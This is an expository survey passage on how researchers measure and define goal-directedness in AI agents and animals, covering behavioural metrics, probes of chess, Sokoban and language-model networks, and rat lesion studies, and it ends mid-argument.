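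Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose but have not run a devaluation experiment on AI agents built from language models, which are programs trained to predict text. The experimenters would reward two identical copies of an agent for particular responses to cues, training one briefly and the other for a long time. They would then make a reward worthless, either by telling the agents that it is worthless or by setting it to zero in a separate phase without comment, and test both copies without feedback.

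The purpose is to compare two explanations of compulsive behaviour, in which a person repeats an action despite its unwanted consequences. If weak goal-directed control is enough to cause it, the agent should keep responding for the worthless reward after both short and long training, and should have learned little about which reward each response earns. If excessive habit causes it, the agent should keep responding for the worthless reward only after long training, and should have learned which reward each response earns. In that case, blocking the agent's internal path from cue to response should make it sensitive to the reward's value again.

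Habits are harder to test for in language models than in rats, because a language model's training text describes how people with strong habits behave, and the model may be continuing that description. To check this, Schulz and Scheuber would have another copy of the model read the history of the experiment's training instead of undergoing it. If that copy behaved in the same way, the experimenters could not tell the effect of the training from the effect of reading about it. They would also ask unrelated language models to predict the results in advance, and would not count a correctly predicted result in favour of either explanation.

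Schulz and Scheuber also warn that devaluation tasks are simple enough to be solved in many ways, so any agent's behaviour alone is weak evidence of how it chooses. For example, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz reported in 2023 that GPT-3, an early language model, showed signs of planning in a two-step task presented as text, but the four-entry rule could produce such signs too. Schulz and Scheuber therefore rely mainly on blocking the path from cue to response in their experiment. This requires separating the parts of the network that handle goals from those that handle habits, which researchers can rarely do in current networks.

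## Can goal-directedness be measured from behaviour?

AI researchers have proposed several formal measures of goal-directedness since 2018. Most depend only on what an agent does in one environment, so the planner, the want-driven agent and the table agent get the same score on the map. An observer who wants to tell the three apart has to change the environment and decide which changes and possible goals to consider.

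Many of the measures start from Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett thinks we are justified in doing this whenever it helps us predict.

### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. A device reacts to its input by a fixed rule, with some random exceptions. An agent takes the actions that best serve a goal, with some mistakes. The observer starts by treating the two explanations as equally likely, then applies Bayes' rule:

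probability that the system is an agent = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed actions averaged over a list of possible goals, and D is their probability averaged over a list of possible devices.

They tried this in a grid world with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. A device chose its move from its previous move and what was directly in front of it. When the system ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was hundreds of millions of times more probable. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times more probable. The agent explanation was also more probable when the system took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach at all.

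The result depends on which agents and devices are on the lists. One system headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. It looked like a device until Orseau and colleagues expanded the list of agents to include ones that occasionally change their goal. If the list of devices includes every possible computer program, it also includes programs that plan, so the device explanation can never be much worse than the agent explanation. To avoid this, Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run.

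A system can be called an agent even if it doesn't plan. The Go-playing program AlphaGo has a component that picks moves without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues say the intentional stance still suits this component, because "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its internal settings.

We can apply the method to the map with dishes F and W as the possible goals and any action in any room as a possible device rule. An agent heading for F with an unknown error rate has a 1/4 chance of taking three correct steps in a row. An agent heading for W has a 1/48 chance of taking the same three steps by mistake, so A is 13/96. The devices give 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/4, so D is 1/36. The probability that the system is an agent is therefore about 83%, and after ten identical runs it is above 99.99%. The observer would get the same figures for the planner, the table agent and even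 the recording.

### Better predictions than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score how much better a utility function predicts an agent's actions than random guessing does. They don't assume that the agent is perfect. For each level of success an agent could have, they take the policy that is as random as possible while still reaching that level. In a single choice, this policy takes each action with a probability proportional to

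exp(β × expected utility of the action)

where β describes how reliably the agent pursues the utility function. At 0 it acts at random, and as β rises it takes the best action more and more often. A negative β describes an agent that prefers bad actions. When there are several steps, the calculation also allows for the agent's later randomness. The score is

score = highest value, over all β, of E[ Σ ( ln p − ln(1/k) ) ]

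where p is the probability the model gives to the action the agent took, k is the number of options it had, the sum covers all its decisions and E is the average over runs. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right. If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores ln 1 − ln(1/2) = 0.69. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model also predicts 80% and the score is 0.19. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a model with a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident.

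This is the known-utility version. If the observer doesn't know what the agent might want, the unknown-utility version takes the highest score over a class of utility functions, such as all those that depend on where the agent is. These functions must not depend on the agent's own actions. Otherwise, one of them would reward exactly what the agent did, and every agent that never randomises would get the maximum score. For the same reason, measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would reveal little.

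MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff between them, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. When the agent acted at random 10% of the time, the known-utility score was 2.4 and the unknown-utility score was 26.1. At 50%, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and at 90% both were below 0.1.

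They then enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured agents that acted optimally.

| Squares in the goal | Known-utility score | Unknown-utility score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Achieving an easier goal is weaker evidence of goal-directedness, because more policies achieve it. The unknown-utility score stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the real one. In the first row, the unknown-utility score should be at least as high as the known-utility score if the class of utility functions includes the real reward. But the method uses a neural network to search for the best utility function, and the search may not find it, so the result is a lower bound.

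### Scores on the map

The route 2, 3, F takes three decisions, with 3, 3 and 4 options. MacDermott and colleagues give each decision one fixed set of options, so we have to adapt their formula by counting the options in the current room. No other route from room 1 is as good, so a model with a very high β predicts every step with certainty, and

score = ln 3 + ln 3 + ln 4 = ln 36 ≈ 3.58 nats

No agent can score higher on three such decisions, so the unknown-utility version also gives 3.58. The planner, the want-driven agent and the table agent all get this score. The formula contains only states, options and actions, so agents with the same policy in the same environment must get the same score.

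The score doesn't distinguish means from ends either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect a target only through an intermediate state, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the target. In the first two decisions on the map, an agent scores ln 9 both for being in room 3 after two steps and for being on its way to F.

Now suppose that someone locks door 2–3, that pushing at the locked door still counts as an option, and that every run stops after 20 steps. The want-driven agent goes to room 2 and waits there.

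| Measure | Both agents, original map | Planner, door locked | Want-driven agent, door locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues: probability of being an agent | 83% | 94% | 0.003% |
| MacDermott and colleagues: score for the map's points | 3.58 | 4.97 | 0 |
| MacDermott and colleagues: score for any utility function over locations | 3.58 | 4.97 | 8.80 |

The first two rows separate the planner from the want-driven agent. In the last row the want-driven agent scores higher because it makes 20 decisions that fit the goal of standing in room 2, while the planner finishes in four decisions, so scores from runs of different lengths are hard to compare. The table agent, which pushes at the door instead of waiting, gets the same scores as the want-driven agent in every row.

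Another way to deal with utility functions made to fit the agent is to penalise complicated ones. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a measure that compares the complexity of policies with that of goals. An agent scores highly if its goal has a short description but any policy that achieves the goal equally well needs a much longer one. A utility function that copies the agent's policy entry by entry is about as long as the policy, so it adds nothing to the agent's score. On the original map, the policy table has only five entries, so no goal could give the agent a high score. The measure also gives the same result for any two agents with the same policy.

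### Would the agent have acted differently?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does, and so could mistake the rock for an agent.

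In the main example, a mouse on an icy floor can go left or right, but slips the wrong way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right finds the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left finds it 30% of the time. If the cheese is moved so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse knows this, the mouse will go left instead. It will also change direction if the floor becomes so icy that the mouse usually slips the wrong way.

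Kenton and colleagues use the same kind of experiment to find out which things an agent wants for their own sake. The mouse would stop adjusting to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, so it cares about its position only as a means to the cheese.

This test distinguishes all three agents on the map. Suppose the two doors in room 1 swap destinations. The next table compares the door each agent takes in room 1 after this change, and after two others, with the door it took before.

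| Change that the agents know about | Table agent | Want-driven agent | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doors lead to each other's rooms | same door | other door | other door |
| The food in dish F is worthless | same door | same door | other door |
| The doors lead to each other's rooms, and every route earns the same points | same door | other door | same door |

In the last row, the planner has no reason to switch, because its choice of room no longer affects its points. The want-driven agent switches anyway, because it wants room 2 for its own sake. By this test, the planner is an agent that pursues food, the want-driven agent is one that pursues the next room, and the table agent isn't an agent.

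But the result can depend on how the agents find out about a change. Kenton and colleagues let them learn from repeated trials, and the observer measures their behaviour after they have finished learning. An agent that learns purely by habit would pass this version of the test, because it would eventually stop walking to a worthless dish. Psychologists avoid this problem by measuring the first response after a change.

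Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on what we include in it. A thermostat would not adapt if someone changed its heater to cool the room, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that a thermostat is not an agent but that a thermostat together with the process that created it is. They say the same about most policies learned by reinforcement, which stay fixed after training. On the map, the table agent would pass if we included a designer who recalculates the table after every change.

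MacDermott and colleagues criticise the method because it relies on an undefined distinction between ordinary variables and the mechanisms that control them. Someone can draw the same mouse problem with or without mechanism variables, and the method finds an agent only in the drawing that has them. They also prefer a score to a yes-or-no answer, but they admit that their score may not hold in new conditions and suggest that calculating it after deliberate changes could help.

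### Do language models use the abilities they have?

An agent can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, count only the second kind of failure as a lack of goal-directedness. Their formula is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

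where each result is an average. A score of 1 means that the agent uses its abilities fully, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

They gave language models tasks with three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements had a typical error of 10%. They also asked the model to estimate the height of a single block, recorded its errors, and simulated how high its towers would be if it measured equally well in the full task. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated ones 16.8 cm and the model's real ones 16.2 cm. Its score is then 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67.

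In another task, the model received the blocks' heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third, it also had to build the towers, while 20% of its actions were replaced with random ones and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined measuring, planning and building.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on the two tasks that involved measuring could have been due to chance. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should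 probably measure them again, then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

Goal-directedness differed from skill. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but did no better than other models when they also had to work out which towers to build. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Encouraging a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not nearly to the level its abilities allowed. The length of the conversation did not fully explain the shortfall, because the Gemini models generally did better when the experimenters led them through the same steps one at a time in a single long conversation.

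A low score may still reflect a competing aim. Companies often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which could discourage repeated measurements. The study left out models that reason at length before answering, because they often invented the environment's replies. Its results therefore describe one group of models from early 2025, in one kind of task.

The test also doesn't show whether a model plans or follows a habit. On the original map, the table agent would score 1, because it earns as many points as any agent could. Everitt and colleagues used how many times a model measured a single block as a separate sign of goal-directedness, and the models ranked in much the same order. But weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action, so a high count could come from habit, and the researchers reported medians instead of means.

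### Missing cheese and vague goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse searches for cheese in a grid that contains none. Every way of moving is then equally good at getting cheese, so a searching mouse looks the same as a wandering one.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent's score is 0 for any utility function it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this, but reply that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get in a grid without cheese, so the measure treats all behaviour there as equally directed at cheese. The best answer is that the score measures evidence of goal-directedness, and MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. An observer can also put some cheese in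 the grid and see whether the mouse goes to it, which is the kind of test Kenton and colleagues propose. The formula that Everitt and colleagues use would give no score in the empty grid, because no policy could do better than chance there, so the formula would divide 0 by 0.

A mouse that reaches some cheese may have wanted that particular piece, any cheese or just relief from hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that we can always add another detail to a goal, and that measures need a precise definition to tell the more detailed version from the original. Further experiments, such as replacing the cheese with bread, can help if the versions lead to different choices. But no finite series of experiments can rule out every more detailed version. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know the mouse's exact goal, but less so for someone who only needs to predict whether it will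 go to the cheese.

Goal-directedness is also harder to measure when agents interact. Suppose two planners start in room 1 and share the food equally if they reach the same dish together. If both go to F, each earns 5 − 3 = 2 points. If one goes to W instead, it earns 4 and the other earns 7. A measure that ignored the other planner would count the first step towards W as a mistake. An observer can correct this by treating the other planner's behaviour as part of the environment, as long as that behaviour stays fixed. But if each planner tries to predict the other, it could be sensible for either one to go to W, and the observer can't tell from the points which one to expect there.

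Rajcic and Søgaard give a similar example with two mice and note that the computation needed to solve such problems grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Kenton and colleagues do allow for several agents, but they guarantee a correct result only if each agent responds optimally to the others. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They accept measures as practical tools but would rather study how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with many agents.

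### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend this doubt to agency in general. They start from the view that an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal and adapt its behaviour to that goal. They argue that to decide whether a system meets each condition, an observer must first make a choice that the system itself does not settle. They call the set of these choices a reference frame.

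The robot with a floor plan is a planner only if we draw its boundary to include the component that calculates the room values. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables we include in a causal model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. We also need a principle for excluding trivial goals, since otherwise we could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so.

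Whether an agent adapts depends on what we count as a change in behaviour. The table agent with 64,000 entries takes a different door when door 2–3 is locked, so we could say that it adapts. We could equally say that its policy never changes, because it always does the same thing when it receives the same information.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. Even if they are right, the answers need not all be equally good. Once two observers agree on the boundary, the possible goals and the changes to test, they will calculate the same scores for the planner and the want-driven agent. Abel and colleagues suggest that observers might choose between frames by their predictive power.

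### One agent with many possible goals

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives a mathematical version of the intentional stance. It describes a system only by its inputs and outputs, and pairs it with an imagined environment that includes a condition for success. The system behaves like a perfectly rational agent if no other policy has a higher chance of success in that environment.

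They prove that a policy is the only optimal policy for some environment and success condition if and only if it never randomises. An observer who knew that environment and condition could then predict everything the system does. But many pairs of environment and condition generally fit the same policy, and the observer can choose both what the agent wants and what it believes about its surroundings.

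The want-driven agent stuck in room 2 illustrates this freedom. We could say that its goal is to be in room 2, or that its goal is dish F and it believes at every step that the door is about to open. If it were right, waiting one step would earn it 10 − 3 = 7 points, compared with 5 for going round the ring. Both descriptions predict that it will keep waiting for as long as we watch.

Limits on the agent change the result. If we compare an agent only with others that have no memory, a policy that randomises can be the only optimal one, as in McGregor and colleagues' example based on the absent-minded driver puzzle. An observer therefore also has to decide which alternatives were open to the agent before judging whether it did the best it could.

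McGregor and colleagues doubt that anyone can tell agents from non-agents by their behaviour, even in principle. Their theorem supports this if the observer may choose any environment and any success condition. Orseau and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the environment and a short list of goals in advance. If the list contains only dishes F and W, and we assume the agent knows about the lock, neither goal explains why the want-driven agent waits in room 2.

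## What does looking inside the agent add?

An experimenter who can inspect and edit what the agents store can tell the planner, the want-driven agent and the table agent apart on the original map, where they behave identically. The planner stores a map of the building. If the experimenter edits that map to list door 2–3 as locked, but leaves the real door open, the planner sets off from room 1 towards room 4. The want-driven agent stores only where its doors lead and how much it wants each next room. Lowering its want for room 3 changes what it does in room 2, but it still walks from room 1 to room 2. The table agent doesn't store where the doors lead, so the experimenter can edit only its five actions.

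Reading what is inside an agent proves less than changing it. In a building that never changes, the current room determines how far away dish F is and which rooms come next. Someone who can read the current room from inside the table agent can therefore work out its next steps, even though the agent doesn't represent them. For this reason, the most convincing studies of animals and networks also damage or alter something inside the agent and watch what it does.

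### Damage to the rat striatum

In 2004, Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton and Bernard Balleine damaged the outer part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, in one group of rats and gave another group sham surgery. Both groups then learned to press a lever for sugar on a schedule with unpredictable waits, which favours habits. The experimenters devalued the sugar for some rats in each group and tested all the rats at the lever.

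Among the rats with sham surgery, those that now disliked sugar pressed about as much as those that still liked it, but among the rats with brain damage, those that disliked sugar pressed less. The sham and brain-damaged rats cut their sugar consumption by a similar amount, so a stronger aversion does not explain the difference. In a second experiment, rats with damage to the inner part of the striatum kept pressing, as the sham group did.

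In 2005, the same researchers and Sean Ostlund reported the opposite effect after training that normally leaves rats goal-directed. Each rat used one action to earn one food and a different action to earn another, then ate its fill of one of the foods. Intact rats then worked less for that food than for the other. Rats with damage towards the back of the inner striatum showed no such difference.

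One injury makes lever pressing more sensitive to the value of the food and the other makes it less sensitive, but rats with either injury still learn to press. Damage that only made rats weaker or more forgetful could not explain both results. The most likely explanation is that a rat has two systems that can each work the lever, and that an observer who sees only the training cannot tell which one is in control.

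The rats in the 2004 study were lesioned before training, so they may never have formed a habit. In 2006, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine instead trained intact rats and then temporarily silenced the outer striatum with a drug. These rats adjusted better when pressing the lever began to delay the sugar, which suggests that the habit had been suppressing a goal-directed system that still worked. Lesions show which regions a rat needs for each kind of control, but not how those regions produce it.

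### A chess program that doesn't search

Artificial neural networks are easier to inspect than brains, and one chess program is a large-scale version of the want-driven agent. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. Their program plays the move with the highest estimate and never simulates the opponent's reply. The network learned from 15.3 billion estimates by Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches ahead. As in the map example, the scores for the next step came from a planner's calculations.

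The largest version reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each requiring a sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so it cannot have solved most of them by looking up stored answers.

Its rating against other programs was much lower, at 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that ratings from the two groups of players may be hard to compare, and that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Humans also tend to resign when losing badly, whereas programs play on, and this program had trouble finishing games it was clearly winning.

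The trouble came from ties between winning moves, because Ruoss and colleagues recorded every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, however many moves it took. In one game, the program could have forced mate in three moves but played a move that led to mate in five. This would have been harmless if it had followed through, but the program has no memory of its earlier moves and might start on a different winning line each turn. The want-driven agent would have the same problem on a map without the step penalty.

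We would expect this drifting from local preferences without a plan, but it is weak evidence that the network doesn't look ahead. Scoring shorter mates higher would give the program an incentive to finish, as the step penalty does on the map. A planner could also drift this way if it valued all wins equally and started its search afresh on every move. The drifting shows only that the program carries no plan over from one move to the next.

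To stop it, Ruoss and colleagues had the program consult Stockfish whenever its five best moves all seemed more than 99% certain to win. Draws by repetition were another problem. They occur when the same position comes up three times, but the network's only input is the current board, which doesn't show whether a position has come up before. The researchers added a rule that scores a move at 50% if it would immediately cause such a draw, but the program still cannot plan to avoid being forced into one.

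A program without an explicit search could still search inside its network. The network computes in a series of layers, and each layer could carry out one step of a search. Among smaller versions that all had the same number of parameters, puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers and 81.3% with sixteen, and adding more layers did not improve it. That fits an internal search, but it also fits better pattern recognition.

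Good chess moves also leave it unclear whether a network plans ahead. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) reports that its network finds a famous king walk from one of Nigel Short's games, and presents this as long-term planning. A network that scored each position well enough could choose the same moves one at a time, without planning ahead.

### Evidence of look-ahead in chess

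In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the move-choosing network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, with the engine's search switched off. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. An experimenter can therefore look for information about a move in the activations for the squares it involves.

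They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. In their main example, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook delivers checkmate. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook's move before it moves the knight.

The researchers first changed the network's activations. They altered the board slightly so that the best move changed, ran the network on the altered board, and copied the resulting activations for one square into its calculation for the original board. The correct first move became much less likely when they did this in a middle layer for the square where the later move would land (the rook's move in the example). The average effect was equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. Copying activations for squares other than this one, the altered square and the square where the first move lands had far less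 effect.

They also found a connection that often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. It is one of about 1.5 million connections of the same kind. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it alone to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%.

Finally, they used their findings about this connection to design a probe, a small program for reading a particular fact from a network's activations. It identified the later move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a copy of the network with random settings, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself.

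The changes to the activations show that the network uses information about a later move to choose its current one, which neither the table agent nor the want-driven agent does. But Jenner and colleagues chose difficult positions, and they don't claim that the network looks ahead in all of them. They also followed only one line of play, so they could not say whether the network compares alternatives as the planner compares the routes to F and W.

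Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined this second point using 609 puzzles that had an alternative line. Disrupting the squares that mattered to one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also used a probe to find information in the network about moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, although the probe was much less accurate that far ahead. The mechanism varied with the position. The connection that Jenner and colleagues found mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and much less in other kinds of puzzle.

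### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable, and choosing each move only for its immediate benefit works badly. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in search and no model of the game's rules.

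Researchers trained probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square of a level, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which side. They also trained probes to predict whether the agent would push a box off the square and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed a route that the network filled in and revised over several rounds of calculation. When the researchers wrote a different route into the activations, which is like editing the planner's stored map, the agent often followed it.

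Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues found similar results in a network of the same type. Their probes predicted the network's future actions, and they could control what it did next by editing its activations with the probes. The network also sometimes walked in circles before it began solving a hard level, which gave it more time to compute, and it solved more levels when it had extra time. An observer who compared each step with the shortest solution would count the circling as a mistake, although it helped the network plan.

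### A plan that the network overrules

Finding a plan inside an agent doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would have chosen if its calculation had stopped at each layer. In many puzzles, stopping at a middle layer would have given the correct move, but the full network chose another. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved under the same selection rules.

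The look-ahead mechanism was still working in the forgotten puzzles. Probes could read the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and interfering with that move's square still made the correct first move less likely. A separate part of the network, which estimates the chance of winning, also rated the correct move higher than the chosen one in 97.0% of cases.

The correct move usually involved a sacrifice, and the network tended to replace it with a quieter move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play, so they adjusted the activations to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice of move. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjustment gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

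The adjustment may do more than uncover answers that the network had suppressed, because with it the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Sandmann and colleagues don't know how the network implements its preference for safety, but they ruled out the possibility that the network was trained to choose the quieter move. The network learns to imitate the results of a search, and when they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move on average.

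A similar agent on the map could contain both the planner and the five-entry table, and follow the table whenever the two differ. If door 2–3 is locked, it works out the route through room 4 but still walks to room 2. It would behave like the table agent, so an observer would have no reason to suspect that it had found the better route. The rats in the 2006 study may have been much like this agent before the drug suppressed their habits.

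### A language model in a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined tests of behaviour with probes. The study used GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model whose weights anyone can download. At each step, the model received a square grid drawn in text, showing the walls, its own position and a goal. It reasoned in writing, then moved up, down, left or right. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes.

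Except in early trials, the model always saw the whole grid. When the researchers hid part of it in those trials, both the model and the larger GPT-5.1-Thinking backtracked needlessly and headed for dead ends they had already seen. Such failures would have made it hard to tell whether the model lacked ability or goal-directedness.

Harder grids made the model less accurate. About 97% of its moves were on a shortest route in the smallest grids and 79% in the largest. The figure was 100% on open floors and 67% in the most maze-like grids. The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start and the goal, which leaves the difficulty unchanged. None of these changes made a significant difference across 300 pairs of grids, so the model was not relying on a habit such as moving right.

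Keys did influence the model. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. With two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The key-collecting agents that Langosco and colleagues trained made a similar mistake, though keys had been useful during those agents' training.

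The probes reconstructed the grid from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it started reasoning. The best probe labelled about 70% of squares correctly and placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the reconstructed grids fell from 75% to 60%, and the information about upcoming moves also changed.

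| What a probe predicted | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| the next move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| the next five moves, all correct | 7.3% | lower | 0.1% |

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model's activations first encode a broad picture of the grid and a longer route, and that reasoning shifts them towards the immediate choice. But random guessing is a weak baseline for the five-move predictions, because routes often continue in a straight line and a probe that had learned only this would also beat it.

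They also checked whether the model's mistakes would have been correct in the grid as the model represented it. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the reconstructed one. This could mean that the model was pursuing the goal with an inaccurate map, but chance could also explain some of these matches. The figure was highest in grids with few walls, where two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so a move can easily be right on an inaccurate map by luck. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one.

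Changing the activations gave less support than in chess or Sokoban. The researchers took pairs of grids in which the model or the goal stood in different places, and copied activations from one grid's run into the other's. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer always changed it when they copied the activations for the grid or for the last point before the answer. But replacing everything the model has calculated about a grid is close to giving it a different grid. The experiment therefore confirms that the model's moves depend on the grid it is given, but doesn't show whether the model uses the map that the probes found.

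### From a plan to a goal

A probe can find information that an agent never uses. Cruz, for example, found traces of the opponent's replies in Leela's network but could not show conclusively that they affected its choice of move. If a probe finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because the agent may store it in a form the probe cannot read. In the gridworld study, the best probe labelled 75.7% of squares correctly, while a simpler probe labelled only 39.1% correctly on the same grids.

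Researchers also have to know what to look for. Jenner and colleagues left out unsolved puzzles partly because the network might have been considering some other line, and they would not have known which. Similarly, a probe trained to find routes to dish F could miss a planner heading for something else. Even a correctly decoded plan doesn't show what the plan is for. A planner that wants food and a planner that wants to reach dish F, whatever is in it, would both have the plan "2, 3, F".

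The forum post *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* therefore requires a goal-directed agent to contain a goal and a separate process that pursues it. The planner on the map has both, since an experimenter could change the stored value of a dish without changing the search. The chess and Sokoban studies provide good evidence of the process, but they don't isolate a goal that someone could replace to make the same process pursue a different end.

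An agent may not store its goal in a form that anyone could isolate. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a mouse can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. They cite experiments by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues (2024) in which activity in mouse brains tracked the animals' progress through a task. They also imagine a mouse that is aware only of searching for something yellow. It finds cheese, but that depends on its surroundings as well as its brain.

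Researchers can avoid defining a goal by training a classifier on examples. In 2024, Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera trained one on the activations of two groups of networks. One group had learned from sparse rewards, which come only occasionally, and the other from dense rewards, which come at almost every step. Xu and Rivera treated the first group as more goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard object that agents can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a classifier may not recognise a mechanism unlike those in its examples.

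To support this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, and found that a classifier given only a network's settings could not tell which task the network had learned. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the classifier had no data from running the networks, whereas the chess and Sokoban probes read activations that a particular position had produced. Anyone who gave the small networks a few items to sort could probably have told the two groups apart.

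Choosing examples is a harder problem for Xu and Rivera, because someone has to decide which networks are goal-directed before training the classifier. On the map, we could train a classifier with planners as positive examples and table agents as negative ones. It would then have to classify the want-driven agent as goal-directed or not, and its examples wouldn't show which was right.

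## If two agents behave alike in every situation, can only one have a goal?

Suppose we extend the table agent's table until it has an entry for everything that could ever happen to the agent, and extend the want-driven agent's wants in the same way. The complete table agent and the complete want-driven agent now take the same actions as the planner, whatever someone does to the doors or the dishes. An observer could still tell the three apart by editing what they store, but not by changing anything outside them.

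Whether all three have the goal of reaching dish F depends on what makes something a goal. Some philosophers and AI researchers think only behaviour matters. Others think the process inside the agent matters too, or the history that produced it.

### Goals as patterns in behaviour

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, claims more for the intentional stance than that it is useful. If we can reliably predict a wide range of a system's behaviour from what it ought to believe and want in its position, he says, then the system really does have beliefs and desires. Applied to the three agents, his view leads to this argument:

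1. A system has a goal if the interpretation that best predicts it as a rational agent includes that goal.
2. How well an interpretation predicts a system depends only on the system's behaviour.
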